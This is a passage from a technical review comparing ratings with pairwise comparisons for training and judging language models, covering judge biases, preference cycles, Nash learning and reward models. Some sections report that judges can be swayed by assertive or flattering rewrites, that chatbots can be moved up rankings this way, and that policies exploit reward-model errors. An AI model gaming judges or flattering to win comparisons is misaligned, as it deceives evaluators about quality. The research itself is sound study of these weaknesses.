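| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
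| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no known answers, so for these the table gives the share of choices on which workers disagreed with one another.

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks, but the margin ranged from 2 points for taglines to 29 for distances. Of these tasks, judging taglines is the most like judging a chatbot's writing. Carelessness may partly explain the large gap for distances, since an error rate of 46% is close to what guessing would produce.

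The times also need careful reading, because they are medians for a whole task. If each item appeared in only one pair, workers who compared gave half as many answers as those who scored. On that assumption, the time per answer was about the same in both formats for circles, ages, piano notes and search results. Comparing took longer per answer for taglines, and clearly less time only for spelling and distances. Workers still got through the same items sooner by comparing, but they gave fewer answers, each with less information.

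Whether fewer errors make up for less information depends on the size of the errors. Shah and colleagues suppose that ratings have random errors with standard deviation σ₁ and comparisons have random errors with standard deviation σ₂. If n answers cover d items evenly, the average squared error in an item's estimated quality is

dσ₁²/n for ratings

and, for comparisons, somewhere between

0.0008κ · dσ₂²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ₂²/n

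Here κ is at most ¼ and shrinks as the items' qualities spread out relative to σ₂. Since n and d enter all three expressions in the same way, collecting more data doesn't change which format is better. Comparing is certain to be better if its upper limit is below the figure for ratings, which requires σ₂ to be less than about a ninth of σ₁. Scoring is certain to be better only if σ₂ is more than about 70 times σ₁. The theorem doesn't settle the cases in between, which probably include most real ones.

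Shah and colleagues therefore also tested the formats on their own data, estimating all the items in a task from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, scores gave a negligibly smaller error (0.350 against 0.358), but comparisons put the paragraphs in a better order. They advise anyone choosing a format to collect a small sample of each on items with known answers and measure the errors.

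### When ratings and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), the first large test of the two formats on language-model responses, found that ratings and direct choices disagreed about 60% of the time. Mechanical Turk workers and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. All the responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant. The 60% includes every case in which one format gave a tie and the other a winner.

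| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Reversals were much rarer than the headline figure suggests, but agreement was still poor. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in more than a third of cases. If the verdicts from the two formats had been unrelated, with each verdict as common as it actually was, they would have matched by chance 33% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Actual agreement was only slightly higher.

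Part of the mismatch between people's ratings and choices arises because 13 workers gave the ratings and a different 13 made the choices. Workers also disagreed with each other on the same task. In comparisons, a fourth worker agreed with the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a point when just one side called a tie. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, and its ratings and choices were no more consistent than people's. GPT-4, a stronger model, gave ratings and choices that disagreed on 50% of a small sample.

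Bansal and colleagues also showed raters two responses together and asked them to rate each one. These ratings implied a different preference from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Some of that difference is noise, since repeated ratings also vary, but the result suggests that seeing a second response changes raters' judgments even when they still give scores.

The format also affected which training data seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices between responses, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Human judges evaluated the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When the judges chose between responses, the win rate rose from 33.9% without any selection to 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the comparison model. When they rated responses instead, the win rate rose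 by 5.0 points with the ratings model and 4.3 with the comparison model, which is effectively a tie on 553 prompts. A company that trained and tested only with comparisons would have seen a clear advantage that did not appear when judges gave ratings.

### The price of a machine's label

Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 machine ratings and $600 for 46,500 machine comparisons, or 0.61 cents per rating and 1.29 cents per comparison. They ran every comparison twice, with the responses in both orders, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. Each run cost about 0.65 cents, almost the same as a rating, so a comparison cost about twice as much.

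The number of labels affects the total cost more than the price of each label does. Rating five responses to a prompt takes five labels and costs 3 cents, while comparing every pair takes ten labels and costs 13 cents. With 20 responses, the ratings cost 12 cents and all 190 comparisons cost about $2.45. A trainer can avoid most of the extra cost by comparing every response with one reference, as *Writing-Zero* does, or by holding a tournament.

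Human labels cost far more than machine labels, whether they are ratings or comparisons. The 4,000 human ratings and 2,000 human comparisons cost about $1,000, or 17 cents each on average. That pays for 33 seconds of work at the workers' wage of $18 an hour. One human label costs as much as 13 machine comparisons or 27 machine ratings.

### Having the same people do both

A fairer test has the same people rate and compare the same items. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues did this for 7,118 pairs of responses, and the best reward models trained on each kind of label alone scored almost the same. They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of a preference. But the annotators saw both responses while rating each one, so the study doesn't measure the effect of judging a response alone.

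Wang and colleagues also report that comparisons were more reliable than ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, annotators reached 0.878 for comparisons and 0.791 for helpfulness ratings. The figure for comparisons was only 0.489 before the researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, removed pairs on which even these differed widely, and removed the 22% of pairs with no overall winner. Much of the reliability therefore came from dropping hard cases. Annotators slightly favored the second response in both formats. It won 5.1 points more often than the first in comparisons and got the higher rating 5.4 points more often, though it may have been better on average.

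The difference was clearer among art experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as brush technique and composition. Five experts judged each painting, both by rating it from 1 to 5 and by comparing it with others in pairs. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and aspect. The experts made 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, which by itself would make the rankings from comparisons steadier, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained with equal numbers of judgments.

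Comparing doesn't always save time. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that people who compared image captions were more consistent than people who rated them, but not significantly faster. Both tasks took about ten seconds, and people spent much of that time reading. Comparing should save more time when the hard part of rating is choosing a number.

### Lawyers and rubrics

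Legal work is such a case. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge work on 30 kinds of legal task, such as drafting questions for a client interview. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the work, with instructions to make each piece excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision and four other qualities. For each task, a lawyer took one piece from each level and either scored all three against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs.

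| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| How often the better version came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 min | 1.92 min |

The second row looks stronger than the first because it combines many lawyers' judgments. Each task had about 17 comparisons for every pair of levels. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 67% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

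Yang and colleagues value their annotators' time at lawyers' rates, between $125 and $1,000 an hour. A comparison takes less time than a rubric score, so it costs $4 to $32 instead of $10 to $79.

Some of the comparisons' lead in accuracy may come from a preference for long documents, since the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after regenerating the weaker version to reverse the difference in length. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the comparisons' lead over chance. If that share applied throughout, comparisons would be right about 56% of the time without the help of length, close to the rubrics' 54%. This probably overcorrects, because a thorough legal analysis needs more words and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

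The experiment also tests comparisons against a checklist rather than a single overall score. When Yang and colleagues looked at individual criteria, about three quarters of the contrasts between levels were ties, so most rubric items didn't pick up the qualities the researchers had varied. A different rubric, or a single score out of ten, might have done better.

### If both formats share the same bias

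Theory can show what must be true for comparisons to train a better policy. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, model a rating as the true reward r, distorted and with random noise added. The distortion can shrink or stretch the gaps between responses, but better responses still get higher ratings on average. In their main example, an annotator with strong opinions gives an average rating of r² on a scale from 0 to 1. Two responses worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap falls from 0.1 to 0.03, so detecting it takes about 11 times as many ratings if the noise stays the same.

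The learner in this theory has a fixed set of ratings and chooses cautiously. For each option it takes the average rating, subtracts a penalty that is larger when there are few ratings, and picks the highest result. Ji and colleagues prove two results against ratings:

- Suppose the data are certain to cover only the best options, and the learner knows the variance of the noise but not its shape. Then there are problems where the expected loss stays above a fixed level however many ratings the learner gets. A poor option with few ratings can have a lucky average that the penalty is too small to cancel.
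- Even if the data cover all options equally, the loss in the r² example can shrink no faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings. With comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, it shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the loss therefore takes 16 times as many ratings but only 4 times as many comparisons.

These results assume that the distortion affects ratings but not comparisons. When Ji and colleagues assume instead that people also choose between options according to the distorted rewards, the advantage of comparisons disappears. For two options, they prove that ratings need fewer labels unless the rating noise is very large.

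When two options are nearly equal, estimating the gap between them from n labels gives a typical error of 2σ/√n for ratings and 2/√n for Bradley–Terry comparisons, where σ is the standard deviation of the rating noise. Ratings are therefore more precise whenever σ is below 1, which is the full length of the reward scale. Ji and colleagues state a higher limit of 2. The advantage of ratings depends on how they model choices. With rewards between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that people prefer the best possible option to the worst only 73% of the time. If people chose more consistently, comparisons could be more precise.

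The theory therefore doesn't settle the question, which has to be tested by experiment. Ji and colleagues say that comparisons have worked better in practice, and infer that they probably contain less bias and noise than ratings. The results with paintings support that view, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* offers little support for it, because its reward models performed almost equally well.

### Judge models and the order of the answers

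A judge model can have weaknesses that people don't share. The best-known one in comparisons is that its verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen-3-4B and 76% with Llama3-8B. Judging each pair in both orders reveals these inconsistencies but doubles the cost.

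Scoring also has an order effect. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that a rubric listing what each score means works like a multiple-choice question. They found that models tend to favour scores in particular positions on the list, and that when one prompt covers several criteria, the order of the criteria also changes the results. For most models, a few random reorderings of the scores reduced the error caused by their order. A trainer who wants to correct for order therefore needs repeated calls for scoring too.

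An inconsistent verdict also does less harm than it seems to when the answers are about equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs account for most of the inconsistency found by the usual measures but matter least for recovering a human ranking. A judge that is inconsistent on near ties may still rank the answers well overall.

### Judges that a confident tone can sway

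Irrelevant features of a response are a more serious problem for training, because a policy can learn to produce them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the losing response in each pair to be more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts, then had the judge evaluate the pair again. The judge switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when comparing and 9% when scoring.

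A second test used responses that all followed their formatting instructions perfectly. The judge was instructed to consider only whether they did so, so every pair should have tied. Scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, while direct comparison produced them in only 2% to 7%.

In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, both scores and comparisons usually identified the better response when the other broke some of its instructions, especially if the violations were serious. After the researchers made the faulty response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. These results partly answer the objection that scores resist distraction only because they hardly change at all.

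They also showed how a developer could exploit this. Rewriting the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in a more assertive style moved them well up a ranking based on comparisons, but changed a ranking based on scores much less. The judges in these experiments were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and none reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Stronger judges that do so may be harder to distract.

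### How well judges agree with people

Other studies favour comparisons, mostly where the differences between responses are real but small. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judge models assessed six candidate pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. Their assessments correlated at 0.71 when they compared candidates with a reference and at 0.36 when they scored each candidate separately. Averaging repeated calls makes either format more reliable, and the paper estimates that a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven calls per candidate for scores and 1.6 for comparisons. Comparisons would still need less than half as many calls if each one had to be run in both orders. They also matched the majority of human judges more often, 73% of the time against 63% to 69% for scores.

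Like the lawyers, all eight judge models in *JudgmentBench* identified the better version more often by comparing than by scoring. GPT-5.4 had trouble with the rubrics partly because penalties cancelled the extra points that better versions earned. Without the penalties, its scores matched the intended order much more closely.

A third result is harder to interpret. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) used judge models to predict people's emotional ratings of news items. A scale built from comparisons ordered the items 2.0 to 5.6 points more accurately than direct scores from GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3.5-Flash. But the scale combined five judges, while each set of direct scores came from only one, so some of the gain may come from averaging judges rather than from comparing items.

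Scoring can also look worse than it is when a judge uses the scale badly. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's ratings of research papers were mostly 6 or 7. When scores are this bunched, a fixed pass mark lets through far too many papers or far too few. The 2026 study found that comparing did better than rating only because of where the scores fell. The advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for each format's rate of favourable verdicts, so comparing had not ordered the papers any better.

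Seeing a second response also doesn't necessarily help a model judge better. Wang and colleagues trained a judge on the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data to read two responses and say which was better. It scored 90.0 at best, about three points below their reward models, which score one response at a time. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) found that scoring candidates separately remained competitive on five benchmarks. Showing the model all the candidates together helped on some tasks, such as choosing which software tool to use. That study tested only one model, with 2 billion parameters, and larger models may compare better.

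### Choosing a format

These results are consistent with each other if judges notice small differences when comparing responses that they miss when scoring them, whether or not those differences matter. Comparing is then the better choice when responses are close in quality and judges can recognise quality but have no scale for it, as with paintings or legal drafting. Scoring is safer when the criterion is explicit and the responses also differ in tone or length, as when checking whether an assistant followed its instructions.

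Scores are also more useful when a trainer wants to discard poor responses, because that requires a threshold, which comparisons don't supply. Wang and colleagues' ratings-based reward model gives scores that mostly lie between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best comparison-based model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark, and these are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

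A few ratings can supply the scale that comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues took the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points when converting comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. With these fixed points, the scores from two conversion methods differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them.

Combining ratings and comparisons can also save money. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) considers cases where a comparison costs three or eight times as much as a rating and the order of the best items matters most. A mixture worked well there because cheap ratings quickly put the items in rough order, and expensive comparisons then refined the order at the top. A trainer who wants the best of many responses faces the same problem, and could rate all of them and compare only those with the highest ratings.

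If the choice is still unclear, a small trial, which Shah and colleagues recommend, costs little compared with a full dataset. The trial should measure accuracy per dollar, because a comparison may require two calls or may take half as long as a score. It should also include pairs in which the worse response is longer or more confident. Otherwise, a judge that favors length or confidence will seem more accurate than it is.

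## Whether preferences fit on a single scale

A trainer can turn even reliable comparisons into rewards only if one number for each response can account for them. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Rewards that rank A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, so no rewards can predict all three preferences. If the trainer collects all three comparisons equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the answers equal rewards and predicts that each answer beats each of the others 50% of the time. If the trainer collects only the first two, the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, although the true figure is 40%.

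A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person has a consistent ranking. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, and everyone follows their own ranking 80% of the time. Two of the three groups put A above B, so A beats B with probability ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20%, or 60%. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. A cycle can also arise across prompts, even when everyone agrees about every answer. If three language models are ranked ABC on one prompt, BCA on a second and CAB on a third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on two prompts out of three.

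### A winner that always exists

Most dueling-bandit algorithms look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time, but a cycle like the one above has none. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík et al., 2015) proposes looking instead for a von Neumann winner, a mixture of options that no option beats more than half the time. In the cycle above, the mixture picks each answer a third of the time. Against A it wins ⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 40% + ⅓ × 60% = 50% of the time, and it does equally well against B and C. A policy that always answered A would lose to C 60% of the time.

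The proof that such a mixture always exists comes from game theory. Two players each choose an option, and each player's payoff is the chance of winning the duel minus the chance of losing it. The rules are the same for both players, so the value of the game is zero. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixture with an expected payoff of at least zero against any opponent. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture consists of that option alone.

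A reward fitted to the same comparisons can favor a different option than the von Neumann winner does. Suppose A now beats B 90% of the time, while the other two figures stay at 60%. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry model ranks A first, because A wins 65% of its duels on average. The von Neumann winner puts a probability of two thirds on C and one sixth on each of A and B, because C beats A, and A's large victories over B do not help A against C.

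Duplicate answers also distort average win rates, which matters for language models because they can write the same answer in many nearly identical ways. In the original cycle, adding a second copy of B raises A's average to 53% and lowers C's to 47%, so A comes first only because an answer it beats appears twice. Adding copies does not change how well the von Neumann winner does against any option.

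Dudík and colleagues extend the idea to contextual dueling bandits, where the context might be a search query. They treat each policy as an option and define the winner as a mixture of policies. One of their algorithms has regret of the order of

√( K T ln N )

for K actions, T rounds and N policies, so a million policies cost little more than a thousand. However, that algorithm stores a weight for every policy. They give two others that avoid this by repeatedly calling an ordinary classification program.

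### Turning the search into a game between two learners

Wang, Liu and Jin had to assume that a reward exists to use their preference-to-reward interface. When preferences may not fit any reward, they look for the von Neumann winner instead and show that ordinary reward-based algorithms can still find it. The trainer makes two copies of the task, puts a separate learner in each, and rewards the learners according to which result a person prefers, as in the Sparring algorithm. This game is at equilibrium when neither learner can do better by changing only its own policy, and each learner's policy is then a von Neumann winner.

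Each learner's opponent keeps changing, so each learner needs an algorithm that works even when an adversary chooses the rewards. If the algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of attempts, the learners need a number of attempts proportional to 1/ε² to get within ε of a von Neumann winner. This version works when preferences depend only on how an attempt ends. For preferences over whole trajectories, Wang, Liu and Jin adapt a more complicated algorithm. The simple version needs a new human comparison for every attempt, unlike the interface.

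### Nash learning from human feedback

A trainer can avoid that cost by training a network to make the comparisons. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for language models. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium described above. Their method works like this:

1. Collect human comparisons and train a preference model. It reads a prompt and two responses, and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle.
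2. Set up a game between two policies, π and π′. The first policy's payoff is P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀), so each side pays the usual KL penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium.
3. In each round, build an opponent by blending the current policy with the starting model. The blend gives each response a probability proportional to π^(1−ηβ) · π₀^(ηβ), where η is the step size.
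4. Have the current policy and the opponent each answer a prompt, and ask the preference model which response is better.
5. Update the policy by multiplying the opponent's probability for each response by exp(η × the response's chance of beating the opponent), then rescaling. With η at 1, a response that wins 60% of the time gains 22% on one that wins 40%.
6. Repeat from step 3.

Pure self-play, in which the policy competes against an exact copy of itself, may never settle. A policy that favours A learns to write C, then B, then A again. Blending in the starting model damps this cycling. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β at 0.1, that guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for each response. For real language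 models, Munos and colleagues use a policy gradient that approximates these steps.

They also argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better. When three groups of nearly equal size each prefer a different answer, maximising a fitted reward means always giving one answer, and a slight change in the groups' sizes switches everyone to another. The equilibrium continues to give each answer about a third of the time. But this comparison omits the KL penalty from reward maximisation. With the penalty's weight β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the ratio of two answers by only about 10%, so ordinary fine-tuning would not jump from one answer to the other either.

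Experiments have not yet shown a clear advantage for game-based training. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had Google's large language model PaLM 2 compare the summaries. The best of 12 game-based versions beat a reward-trained model 59.8% of the time, but only five of the 12 beat it more than half the time. A model trained purely by self-play won 48.9% of its contests, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment does not establish which approach is better, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the game into a series of easier ones with stronger penalties, which removes a restriction on how weak the original penalty can be. The resulting algorithm, Nash Prox, matches but does not surpass the best existing results.

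### How often people's preferences form cycles

Methods that handle cyclic preferences offer little advantage if cycles are rare. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) reports dueling-bandit data from arXiv.org's search engine, where researchers compared six ranking functions in every possible pairing. The results contain no cycle, and the functions can be ordered from A to F so that none loses to one below it.

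The exact win rates fit a single scale less well. A beat B 55% of the time and B beat D 56% of the time, yet A beat D only 54% of the time. C beat D 54% of the time and D beat E equally often, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies that C beats E 58% of the time, but the actual figure was 51%. The differences are small, and some may be sampling error.

Interleaved Filter relies on strong stochastic transitivity when it prunes options. In the first example, A's margin over D would have to be 1.5 times as large to meet that condition, because it must at least match B's margin over D. In simulations with 500 options, Interleaved Filter's regret began to grow faster than the number of options when this factor reached about 1.3. Yue and Joachims's alternative, Beat-the-Mean, duels each option against randomly chosen rivals and removes the one with the lowest win rate once it is clearly behind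 the best. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of options, but the guarantee worsens with the seventh power of the factor, or about 17-fold at 1.5.

Six options may be too few to reveal cycles. Dudík and colleagues sampled sets of ranking functions from a pool of 136 and simulated clicks from users looking for general information on a topic. The chance that one function beat all the others fell rapidly as the sets grew. The cycles were small, however. In more than a million samples, the von Neumann winner never included more than five functions, and in the vast majority it included one or three.

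*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of a preference cycle among language-model responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. One version of the theorem assumes that at least three labellers each rank the responses in a completely random order, an assumption the paper describes as too restrictive. Another version allows some responses to be more popular than others. Neither version measures how much a cycle matters, and a cycle among three mediocre responses out of a thousand has no effect on which response is best.

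There is little direct evidence on whether people's preferences between texts fit on a single scale. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists. Even Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares anonymous chatbots, has few votes on most pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) started with 57,477 contests between 64 chatbots but kept only 74 of the 2,016 possible pairs after requiring 100 decisive votes per pair and a connected set of models.

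### Telling a cycle from noise

Judgments can form a cycle even when the underlying preferences don't. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, with A beating B and B beating C 60% of the time, and A beating C 69% of the time. If one person judges each pair once, the three judgments form a cycle 22% of the time. This rises to 28% if the preferences are cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A 60% of the time each, and it is 25% if all three judgments are random. Only repeated judgments of the same pairs can distinguish these cases, and preference datasets seldom contain them.

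Judge models are easier to test because they can judge every pair. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges of answers to varied instructions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested newer judges on long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on summaries.

| Judge | Text judged | Violations of transitivity |
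|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 21–23% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 4–8% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| Four other judges | Summaries | 0.8–4.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rate is close to what coin tosses would produce, and Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspect that the model could not distinguish the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's violations were most common when the three answers came from models of similar quality, which also suggests near-ties. Part of the inconsistency came from the order in which the answers appeared. When the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged over all the instructions, no cycle remained among the 20 models they ranked. In the summaries, the violations were concentrated in a few documents.

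Random noise does not fully explain why language models' choices depart from a single scale. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four categories, repeating the comparisons with varied wording and order. They then simulated how often strong stochastic transitivity would appear to fail if the choices came from one score per item plus random noise. In nearly every case, the actual choices violated it more than the simulated ones. A statistical model that mixes several rankings, each internally consistent, often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

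Two of the categories were the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes, where a single correct scale exists. Even so, it took nearly five rankings to describe one model's choices about city populations. A model can therefore violate the condition for reasons other than conflicting values, such as uneven knowledge of the cities. It can also violate the condition without any cycles in its choices, so these violations do not show how often A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

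### When people want different things

Pooled preferences can give a consistent ranking that is still wrong. Suppose 70% of users are experts who find a brief answer worth 0.5 and a longer, explanatory one worth 0.2. The other 30% are beginners, who find the brief answer worth 0 and the long one worth 1. The brief answer has an average value of 0.35 and the long one 0.44. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, the brief one wins 70% of comparisons, and a reward fitted to the pooled votes will favour it.

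Inconsistent choices can help here, because experts have less at stake and may waver more. Suppose each person's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in value multiplied by a number b that measures how sharply choices respond to value. When b is 1, the long answer wins 52% of the pooled comparisons, and the trainer picks it, correctly. When b is 5, the brief answer wins 57%, and the trainer picks the wrong one. Nash learning would also pick the brief answer, since it is then the Condorcet winner, and collecting more votes would not help either method.

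This is the information loss that Whitfill and Slocum describe, but between people instead of between prompts. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it with a quantity called distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method achieves. In the example with b at 5, distortion is 0.44/0.35, or 1.26. They prove that if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

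(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

however many people take part. Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. For training on a fitted reward without a KL limit, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of the same expression. They also show that its guarantee is strictly worse than Nash learning's and grows at least about as fast as b.

| b | How often a person prefers an answer worth 1 to one worth 0 | Nash learning's worst case | Upper bound for a fitted reward |
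|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the limit uses a population whose votes split 50–50 on every pair of answers. With b at 5, suppose 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and the other answers at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so no algorithm can identify the special answer from the votes, even though it is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other. The absolute loss is small, because the averages are 0.025 and 0.010 on a scale that runs to 1.

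Adding a KL limit can make the distortion from fitted rewards grow exponentially in b. This happens when most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never writes. The fitted rewards then mainly reflect how other answers do against that one, and may rank the others in the wrong order. Because the KL limit keeps the policy from using the popular answer, it is left with the others, whose rewards are the least reliable. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the starting model's own responses, as they often do in practice.

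Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using ratings that 3,369 people gave four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, trained on these, and used held-out ratings to measure welfare. They report distortion for the worst-off of the overlapping groups, which included parents and coffee experts.

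| Method | Distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, same mixture for everyone | 1.28 |
| Picking a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| A policy that takes people's groups into account | 1.08 |

Nash learning increased average welfare across the population but left some groups worse off than random choice did. Serving different mixtures to different people helped more than finding the best single mixture for everyone. An assistant that knows whether a user is a beginner could likewise adjust its mix of brief and long answers. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly using a reserved sample of the ratings, so arbitrary groups might benefit less.

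### Whether one reward is close enough

Defenders of a single reward can accept all of this and reply that the Bradley–Terry model only has to be a good approximation. Some of the best evidence for them comes from studies of where it fails. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same language model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. Correcting for this improved the predictions but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that rankings depended on which language model the others were compared against. They instead compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results, which raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%.

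Both results concern whole models, averaged over many prompts and voters. Averaging can hide cycles in preferences among the answers to a single prompt, which are the answers used in training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to testing for cycles at that level. In its experiment, a judge that read both responses picked the better one less often than reward models that scored each response separately. But each pair in its benchmark has one right choice, so representing a cycle can't raise a model's score.

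In a better test, many people would judge the same triples of answers. The trainer would then fit a reward model and a preference model of the same size to the same data, and compare how well they predict the share of votes on new triples. If the preference model predicted no better, cycles would be too rare or too slight to matter. The trainer could also train one policy with each model and have people compare the two policies. If the reward model is adequate, its policy should not clearly lose.

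Neither test would detect distortion. In Gölz and colleagues' example, voters split evenly on every pair, so a single reward predicts the votes perfectly but cannot identify the answer worth 2.5 times as much. To find out whether pooling has sacrificed some users' interests to those of others, a trainer needs ratings, stated sums of money or some other cardinal feedback that measures how much each answer is worth to different people.

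## How far a learned reward can be trusted in training

Even if a single number for each response describes people's preferences well, a reward model only estimates that number, and the policy can learn to exploit errors in the estimate. To measure the damage, researchers have hidden a known reward from a learner and tested how well a learned reward replaces it. They have also compared reward-model training with DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairwise preferences.

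### Games with the score hidden

Simulated robots and video games suit the first kind of test because a program already computes the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid that reward from the learning agent and asked people to compare its behaviour. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learned to predict their choices from the total reward it assigned to each clip, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers adjusted the formula to allow for a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, because people make careless mistakes even when one clip is much better. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward while the contractors kept comparing new clips.

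In some runs, a program that could see the true reward made the comparisons in place of the contractors.

| Task | Comparisons | Result, against training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robots | 700 | Nearly as good on all eight |
| Eight simulated robots | 1,400, by the program | Slightly better |
| BeamRider and Pong | 3,300, by the program | As good or close |
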